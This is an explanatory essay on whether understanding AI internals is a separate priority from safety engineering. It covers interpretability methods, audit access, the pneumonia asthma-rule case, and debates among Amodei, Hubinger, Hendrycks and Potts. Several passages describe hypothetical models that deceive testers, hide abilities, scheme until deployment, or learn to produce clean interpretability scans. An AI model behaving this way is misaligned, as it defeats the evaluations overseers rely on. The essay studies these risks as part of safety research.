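# Whether making AI systems understandable is a separate goal from safety engineering

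## What it means to understand an AI system and what it means to test one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, in terms people can follow. Safety engineering is the much older discipline of finding hazards, designing safeguards against them and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both bear on whether people can rely on an AI system. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is a goal in its own right or part of safety engineering, and the disagreement starts from the unusual way current AI systems are made.

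### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, a programmer can find the faulty line of code. A neural network, the kind of system behind current chatbots, has no such line because it computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic. An input, such as a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the new numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

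Developers choose the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure, but they don't choose the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, which begin as random values. In training, a computer feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The code fully describes this procedure but doesn't describe what the network will end up doing.

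*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a network that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum was greater than 12. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the network used Fourier transforms, which rewrite quantities as combinations of waves. Its correct answers alone were equally consistent with the method a person would use.

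Access to every number doesn't solve the problem either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs it. For the clock-face network, the goal is the correct sum, the algorithm is the method with waves, and the machinery is a set of multiplications on a chip. Researchers know a network's machinery completely and can alter any part of it, but they usually don't know the algorithm.

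The clock-face network also illustrates faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation a model actually performs. The explanation "It adds and subtracts 12" predicts every answer the network gives, but it is unfaithful because the network computes those answers in a different way.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader sense, taken from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, understanding a topic means, roughly, having a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact, is open to correction and supports nontrivial inferences.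 The paper applies this to the people who decide whether to deploy a system, who need to grasp the decision, the system in its surroundings and the reasons for thinking it safe. A manager could meet much of that standard while knowing little about the system's activations, for instance because the system can only draft letters and a clerk reads each one before it goes out. Someone who says that safety requires understanding may mean either sense.

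### Looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that tries to recover the causal steps by which a trained network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such work to deal with the network's internals and to test cause and effect by intervening on them. For example, researchers might train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence is about a river. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the output changes before they can say that the information plays a causal role.

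The obvious place to look for such information is a single neuron, meaning one position in a layer. In the ideal case described by Barez and colleagues, a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when researchers change its value. Few neurons are this specific, and many respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. One widely used explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can spread each concept over many neurons and so represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

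Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to stand for a recognisable concept, such as "bank" meaning a financial institution rather than a riverside.

A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding them. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder holds one stored pattern for each entry of z, scales the patterns by the entries and adds them up to give x̂, an approximation of the original x. In its common form, training reduces the quantity

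‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the error of the approximation, the second grows with the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder thus has to rebuild each set of activations from a handful of ingredients. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a given ingredient is active and propose a name for it. Sharkey and colleagues report one sparse autoencoder with 16 million such ingredients for GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. The approximation loses some of what the model computes, and the proposed names need checking.

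Sharkey and colleagues call this approach reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, guess what the parts do and test the guesses. In the opposite approach, researchers start with a concept that people already care about, such as deception, and search the network for something that corresponds to it. Probes belong to this second approach, which can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

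All of these techniques depend on what an auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes this access in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs; for example, an auditor types questions and reads the answers. With white-box methods, the auditor can also read or change the internals, including weights and activations. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

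Interpretability needs white-box access, but much white-box work is a stronger form of testing and need not produce understanding. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate which odd string of characters will make a model break its rules, and may learn nothing about why the string works. Retraining a model slightly to see whether a dormant skill comes back also requires the weights and explains just as little.

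### Testing and safety engineering

Behavioural testing, also called evaluation, means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. A developer may give a model 500 programming tasks and count the working solutions, or hire people to try to coax dangerous instructions out of it. The tester sees the model's outputs for only a finite sample of a vast set of possible inputs, and has to infer how it behaves on the rest.

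Such tests have large practical advantages. Barez and colleagues, who write about the alternative, describe them as fast, cheap and easy to run at scale. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also notes that AI systems suit this kind of testing because anyone with access can query them repeatedly.

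Safety engineering takes in a good deal more than testing. The International Organization for Standardization defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", in the wording that DNV (2018), a certification company, quotes. That definition makes room for risk that remains, and so directs attention to the whole arrangement in which a product operates. Fox and Thomson, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found four kinds of measure in the literature on software that advises doctors:

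- rigorous software engineering, to make the underlying platform reliable;
- quality control of the medical content and the scientific evidence behind it;
- management of hazards while the system is in operation;
- documentation thorough enough for users and others to review the system's quality and safety.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in use. A developer who trusts a system without checking it lacks assurance, even if the system turns out to behave acceptably.

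Engineers often set out the justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a hospital infusion pump, the main claim might be that the pump will not deliver a fatal overdose on a general ward. The argument might divide this into claims about the dosing software, the mechanical valve and the alarm, supported by test records, a proof about part of the software and a study of how quickly nurses respond. Some AI developers and government bodies now consider safety cases suitable for decisions about advanced models. The format does not specify whether the evidence should come from outside the system or from within it.

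### Where the question came from

The question predates the success of neural networks. John Fox, who developed decision software at a cancer research institute, raised a version of it when the leading AI products were expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) described growing concern about catastrophes whose causes nobody would be able to establish. Fox wrote that if a system's decisions led to errors, it had to be possible to find the reasons afterward.

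By 1993 Fox was asking for more than empirical testing. He observed that many branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because their design theories could predict how a structure would fail before anyone built it, and that AI had no equivalent. In the preface to *Safe and Sound* (2000), Fox and Subrata Das expressed the point as two questions, "do they work?" and "do they work for good reasons?" Both passages reached a later audience through *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI that he then directed.

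*Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) explains that Fox and Das wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give some guarantee of quality, because their software would take part in the care of real patients. They developed PROforma, a logic-based language in which designers specify what a medical program should do. "Good reasons" in such a system are reasons that its designers wrote down. Fox did not think this was enough, and he warned in the 1993 text that formal methods protect only against conditions that the designers anticipate, and that no team can foresee every circumstance in which a system will operate.

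Neural networks contained no written reasons to inspect. Blay Whitby, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, said in 1996 that one can know that such software works and test it on a number of cases, but typically cannot know exactly how it works. Muehlhauser summarised what he took to be a common view: black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, and being able to inspect the system allows further methods of verification, but unfortunately many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. He therefore suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent.

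He also doubted parts of it. A system of 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he asked whether that would still hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He also asked whether the family of methods a system belongs to reliably predicts its transparency, and how much its transparency depends on the quality of the interface used to inspect it. These questions count against treating transparency as a fixed property of a method. A large enough set of readable rules may be too much for anyone to follow, and good tools may make a network easier to follow than it would be from its weights alone.

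The most capable systems since then have been neural networks, so research has gone largely into techniques for explaining opaque methods. Barez and colleagues trace some of the steps. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of features connected by algorithms that people could learn to read. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights.

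### Four meanings of "a distinct priority"

People who call understanding a distinct priority may be making any of four claims. The most modest is that it requires different methods and skills from safety engineering. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a strange science because its practitioners run experiments to explain an object whose mathematical description they already have. This differs from safety engineering work such as listing a product's hazards or designing a backup valve. But people with different skills can share a goal, as surgeons and anaesthetists do.

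A bolder claim is that understanding can establish things that testing cannot. Of the four claims, it depends most on experiment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a missing capability. A test can confirm that a model can do something, but a failed attempt does not prove that it cannot, so they think mechanistic methods are needed in such cases. They also acknowledge that much of the field assumes mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

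Understanding an AI system may also be worthwhile when it adds no safety. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-designed tool may represent something about proteins that biologists do not yet know. This would be a reason to study the network even if it were harmless.

Finally, some claim that understanding deserves its own share of effort and money. Muehlhauser made a suggestion of this kind in 2013. Research agendas do not always divide the field that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, groups its main report under risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control and societal resilience, and has no separate heading for interpretability. Headings are weak evidence about budgets, however, because funders can support work on a model's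 internals as "evaluation" or "verification".

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. A regulator might believe that examining a model's internals can reveal what tests miss, but refuse to give this work a separate budget because the methods are immature. A funder might doubt that interpretability has made any system safer yet, but still fund it separately because she expects product teams with deadlines to neglect slow research. A scientist who studies neural networks out of curiosity doesn't need to have a view about safety.

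Some people see understanding as a separate goal. They think people should know how an AI system produces its behaviour, and that this deserves its own research effort. Others think tests and engineered safeguards can make a system acceptably safe even if nobody can explain its internals. Still others regard understanding as one of several safety engineering tools, to be judged by what it adds to the evidence that a particular system is safe in a particular use.

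## The case for understanding as a separate goal

People who treat understanding as a separate goal start from a limit on what behaviour can reveal. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers who know how a system's parts work together can anticipate its response to inputs that nobody has tried. The argument has four steps:

1. Testers can try only a small sample of the situations in which a system will operate.
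2. Many different internal mechanisms would produce the same results on that sample.
3. Those mechanisms can produce different behaviour in other situations.
4. Someone who knows which mechanism is present can therefore make predictions about other situations that test scores alone don't support.

### Why test results leave the mechanism open

A model might take 20 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant and answer yes or no. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. A tester who tries 10,000 of them leaves 1,038,576 untried, and the model could give either answer to each, so 2 to the power of 1,038,576 different rules would produce the same test results.

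Most of those rules are absurd, and training does not select among them at random, which is why good test scores usually carry over to similar cases. The argument therefore needs mechanisms that training could plausibly produce and that give the same answers on the tests but different answers in use. The clock-face network isn't an example, because its wave-based method gives the same answer as the ordinary method to every sum.

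CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet, comes closer. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and suggested that other labels would work too. A tester can confirm the weakness without looking inside the model, but has to think of trying a label first. Kästner and Crook imagine a similar flaw in a system that scans airport luggage for weapons.

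Chris Olah and colleagues worked out in some detail how a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detected curves. The mechanism involved about 50,000 of the network's weights, spread over five layers, but the method was simple. Early neurons detected edges, later ones combined the edges into lines, and the last combined the lines into curves. The researchers used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves in general and not to a few curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same design, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. A description that lets someone build a working copy is strong evidence of understanding, though detecting curves is a far simpler task than the ones that worry safety researchers.

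### A readable model and a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one set of patients, the best neural network scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The project still rejected the neural networks as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

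Another model in the project, which produced readable rules, had prompted the decision. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

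Acting on the rule could have killed people. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and with this rule it would have favoured sending asthmatic patients home, away from the treatment that had kept them alive. A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care and the rule would have improved the model's score. The records fit equally well with asthma protecting people and with people with asthma getting better treatment. These explanations predict different outcomes only when the model starts to change who gets treated.

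The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed removing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommended against admitting them.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 characteristics, such as age, temperature and blood test results. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It has the form

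g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts that probability into a risk score (its log odds), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one characteristic, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics. A doctor can look at every curve. Because the contributions simply add up, she can also delete or redraw one and leave the rest in place. For a sense of scale, a total score of −2 means a 12% risk of death and a score of −3 means about 5%.

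The readable model lost no accuracy against the other methods that the researchers compared on these patients:

| Method | AUC for pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Readable model, single characteristics only | 0.854 |
| Readable model with pairs | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many small decision rules and are hard to read. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the best readable model.

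The new model had also learned the asthma rule, and the researchers could remove it by setting one curve to zero. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The rule-based system of the 1990s had missed both patterns. In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana later wrote that the old neural network had probably learned similar rules about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing. The heart-rate curve showed that nobody in the dataset had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had treated such rates as normal and entered zero. Testing on these patients therefore could not have shown how a model handled an actual reading in that range.

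The case fits the four steps well, but it supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. Nobody looked inside the neural network, so we can only infer that it had learned the asthma rule. The researchers found the rule in models that were readable by design, which doesn't show that anyone could have recovered it from the network. A black-box test could also have found the rule, by entering pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in whether they had asthma. With 46 characteristics, a tester could have tried each in turn, but a language model has no such short list of inputs to test.

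Doctors also could not judge the rule just by reading it, because they had to know about the intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing treatment, and needs to be repaired only before it is used to guide treatment.

### Anthropic's plan for a scan of AI models

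In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the argument to language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". Amodei thinks this lack of design makes it hard to rule out harmful behaviour that nobody intended. He is especially worried about deception, because a model that deceives people might also deceive its testers. He compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

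Amodei wants something like a medical scan for AI models, one very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's rules. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem by further training and scan again. He warns them against training directly on what the scan shows, because a model trained until its scan looked clean might have learned only to produce clean scans. He therefore wants interpretability kept apart from training so that it stays useful as a check, which is a reason for separation that has nothing to do with budgets.

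In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He feared this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

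Anthropic has since reported wider use of interpretability, but it hasn't published a figure that would show how close it is to the 2027 goal. In a later essay, quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei wrote that the company had begun to use mechanistic interpretability in "audits" of new models before release. In February 2026 the company set a goal, now archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), that by 1 October its model assessments would use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is much less demanding than detecting most problems. Even so, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the interpretability parts, compared with high confidence for the rest, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the release date.

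Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that interpretability has become an important part of the company's assessments, and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. The company had tested its safety arguments on deliberately flawed models less extensively than it intended. The roadmap sets no target for the share of problems that interpretability should detect. On this evidence, Anthropic routinely uses interpretability, but outsiders can't tell whether interpretability finds most problems or only a few.

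### Testing the developer's understanding

Two years before Amodei's essay, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different way to put understanding into practice. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he suggests that evaluators examine the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it", and this requirement would become stricter as models became more capable.

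Hubinger accepts behavioural tests of what a model can do, but he is concerned about tests of its aims. If a model is hiding an ability, developers can train it on the relevant task, which tends to bring the ability out because poor performance counts as error. But a model that behaves well only to pass a test of its aims already gets a perfect score, so the same kind of training has no error to correct. Hubinger also thinks that checking for deception could be harder than avoiding it. An evaluator who looks for deception in a finished model may face a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, while a developer who prevents deception from arising need not face one.

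This is why Hubinger worries about standards. If regulators and companies come to treat a model as safe once it passes an outside auditor's behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to spend money on making sure their models aren't deceptive, and it might become nearly impossible to persuade them to. In a 2026 policy essay, Amodei calls for mandatory technical testing of the most advanced models, based on American aviation regulation. Such a law could produce the situation Hubinger fears if it required tests of outputs alone.

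It would be hard to write a better law at present. Hubinger admits that nobody knows how a developer could prove that it understands a model, and he finds problems with each method he considers:

- **Causal scrubbing** checks an explanation by replacing the parts of the computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the behaviour survives. The empty explanation "every part matters" would pass, because it leaves nothing to replace.
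- **Auditing games**, in which investigators try to tell altered models apart, measure how good the investigators' tools are. They don't measure how well a developer understands a particular model.
- **Prediction** asks the developer to forecast how its model will behave in new situations. A developer could do well by training a similar model and watching it, and would understand neither.

He would accept any method, not just mechanistic interpretability, that gave enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. In later comments he suggested that, if AI progress is slow enough, developers might only have to explain each failure after it happened. Explaining every past failure would be a high standard to meet, but it would not help with a first failure too serious to recover from.

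Hubinger's doubts about prediction are a problem for the four-step argument, in which the benefit of understanding is better prediction. Evaluators can check predictions only in situations they can create. If a model would misbehave only in a situation they can't create, accurate predictions elsewhere may not show that the developer understands what would cause the misbehavior.

### The case for full understanding

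Some researchers want to understand neural networks completely, a programme known as ambitious mechanistic interpretability. Its defenders argue that knowing how a network works internally can help researchers distinguish between hypotheses when external evidence cannot. A model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well now so that it can pursue some other aim later. Another thousand good results might fit both hypotheses equally well, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

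They compare this to fixing a program. A programmer can add commands that print a few values as the program runs, and guess from these what is going wrong. Each attempt gives her a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. With a debugger, a tool that shows the program's state at each step, she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were false.

They also argue that today's safety methods may stop working on future models that are built differently. In their view, developers who know why a method works have a much better chance of predicting this than developers who have only behavioural results from current models.

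The programme has made measurable progress on small problems. In 2022 researchers explained one simple language behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels. Researchers have since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained the newer models specially to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show equal progress on ordinary models. The programme's defenders also acknowledge that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of success they can devise.

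Critics doubt that the goal is achievable. A large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and a complete answer to even one question requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. Critics add that if defenders settle for good but incomplete explanations, their programme differs little from the practical work it was meant to surpass. Kästner and Crook reply to a similar objection that patterns recur within a network and that useful explanations need not cover every weight. That is a fair defence of partial understanding, but a model's scheming could depend on the part left unexplained.

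### Whether understanding is necessary

The four steps show that tests alone cannot guarantee good behaviour in untested situations, but not that people must understand the mechanism to be safe. A hospital could use the pneumonia model only to add patients to the admission list, never to remove them. Then no patient would be sent home because of the asthma rule, whether or not anyone knew about it. Understanding is necessary only when no such safeguard would work and the possible harm is too great to rely on tests alone. Amodei and Hubinger expect very capable models to create that situation, and their case depends on this forecast as much as on the four steps.

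Understanding also has to be good enough for the decisions that depend on it. Before deploying a powerful model, developers may need to show that it contains no bad rules, which is harder than finding one. Researchers can test an explanation of a network's internals with only a limited number of experiments, so other explanations may also fit the results. Intervening on the network can rule out many of these, but may still leave more than one.

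In all these arguments, apart from some moral and legal ones, understanding matters because it would make AI safer. They therefore support a separate research programme more than a separate goal. The best practical argument for such a programme is that the work takes a long time to produce practical benefits. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic's interpretability research had no commercial value for about its first four years, and that the company funded it because he and his colleagues saw it as a public good. A product team that had to justify its costs at each release would probably have dropped the work well before then.

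## The case for relying on tests and engineered safeguards

A hospital that uses the pneumonia model only to add patients to its admission list doesn't need to know about the asthma rule. People who favour tests and engineered safeguards think much of AI safety can work this way. They would measure how a system behaves in the conditions where people will use it, restrict it to those conditions, and build barriers against the remaining failures.

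### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for about half a century and are still unsure why it helps. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

Plausible explanations have sometimes been a worse basis for treating patients than clinical trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died more often than those who did not.

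Some writers on medical ethics conclude that hospitals should choose diagnostic systems by their accuracy in trials, even if nobody can explain their answers. A less accurate system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for further tests, so a general preference for systems people can understand could lead to more deaths. They would treat AI systems much like drugs. A regulator would approve each system for named uses after a trial against current practice, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy as their patients and treatments changed.

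They also draw a different lesson from the asthma rule: the hospitals needed to work out which question their data could answer, then test the model on the exact decision they wanted it to make. Doctors treat people with different histories differently, so the records probably misrepresented many other patients' underlying risk too. Reading the rules might even do harm if a doctor mistook a plausible association for a cause. This is a fair account of the error, although the researchers discovered the error by reading a rule.

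Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave this attitude a philosophical basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

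- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world;
- checks that the results survive small changes in the assumptions;
- the record of earlier successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

There is less of this evidence for a language model than for a weather simulation. Its designers never wrote equations for how it should answer, so they have nothing equivalent to check the program against. A new model also has a short record, and its predecessor's record may not apply to it.

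The comparison with medicine has a similar weakness. A drug trial is informative because the people in it resemble the patients who will take the drug later. People use chatbots for purposes that the testers never tried, and some users search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A language model may also detect a test and act differently, which a drug cannot do. A system that only reads eye scans avoids most of these problems, because later scans will look much like the ones in its trial. The medical argument is therefore strong for AI with one narrow task but much weaker for a general-purpose model.

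Some philosophers also dispute it within medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, however well it did in its trial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together. If so, trials should measure their combined performance. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that nobody can explain.

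### Other ways to reach the same aims

Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability more directly in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that the term is unclear and that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as justified confidence in a system's outputs, protection against discrimination, and a way to settle disagreements between an algorithm and a human expert. In her view, people can achieve these aims by other means.

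Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending model discriminates against women. It can compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid, as far as it can tell from its records. It can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and check whether the past decisions used to train the model were discriminatory. A description of the model's calculations might add little. The model could rely on a dozen facts that are each slightly more common among women, and the bank would still have to measure their combined effect on who gets a loan.

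Testing can also help settle disagreements between an AI system and a human expert. If a diagnostic system flags a tumour and a radiologist sees none, the hospital can check which of them has been right more often in similar cases, or it can order a biopsy. Either would probably settle the question better than an explanation of how the system processed the image.

These substitutes work because someone has already identified the concern. The bank knew to ask about women, but the pneumonia researchers feared errors they had not thought of. A tester could try each of the 46 characteristics in their data, but a harmful rule might instead depend on one of the 1,035 pairs or 15,180 sets of three.

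Krishnan's argument therefore has trouble with one aim, finding dangers that nobody has thought of. Interpretability doesn't automatically achieve this either, since a probe for deception, like the bank's paired applications, only tests for a problem someone has already thought of. The reply to Krishnan depends on methods in which researchers examine a network without deciding in advance what to look for.

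### Systems too complex for a short explanation

Critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability can succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather. Both consist of a huge number of parts that affect one another weakly and in complicated ways. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking each molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is similarly a mistake for researchers to try to explain a model neuron by neuron.

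They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind is probably too short to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, while the explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long before.

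A summary can still describe what a model usually does, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that it would leave out unusual cases, where the risk often lies. For example, "the car brakes for people in the road" may be true on almost every journey, but it doesn't establish whether the car will brake for someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road.

A related but stronger argument is that the behaviour of some systems can be predicted only by running them. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but many ecosystems probably allow no such shortcut. If the same is true of an AI system in its surroundings, knowledge of its internals cannot replace a test.

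These arguments count against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a single behaviour may still have one, as researchers found for curve detection in InceptionV1. Tests also leave out unusual cases. For example, 10,000 test journeys may not include a bicycle on an unlit road. And if the only way to predict a system is to run it in the settings where people will use it, testers can't fully predict it either, because they can't reproduce all those settings.

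Hendrycks and Hiscott also write that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability for more than a decade, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. They cite a series of methods that disappointed, including sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind stopped prioritising in March 2025. They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

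Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside models, however. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without trying to trace each one's contribution. They say that researchers have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. This work requires white-box access. Like the supporters of testing, they believe that developers can make a model safer without knowing its mechanism, but they would engineer its internals as well as its surroundings.

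In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had already raised similar doubts, arguing that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Segerie particularly doubted that researchers could list a model's features and check for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would help with a shooting or to one that would report it. He also observed that interpretability researchers usually explained phenomena that others had already noticed in models' behaviour. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he wrote, it had most likely found it by ordinary prompting.

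Segerie wrote before researchers had extracted millions of features from large models, so his account of the methods is out of date. But finding more features doesn't answer his point about the gun, because the danger depends on what the model does with a feature.

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, replied to sceptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He says that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Complexity has not made biologists give up on understanding living things. He also denies that an engineering field can do without theory, and compares the idea to structural engineers deciding that they don't need models of wind.

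Potts lists cases in which studying networks led to better networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier to design one that set a record for accuracy. Researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped later models handle much longer texts. These examples counter the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful, but most of them improved models' capabilities rather than their safety.

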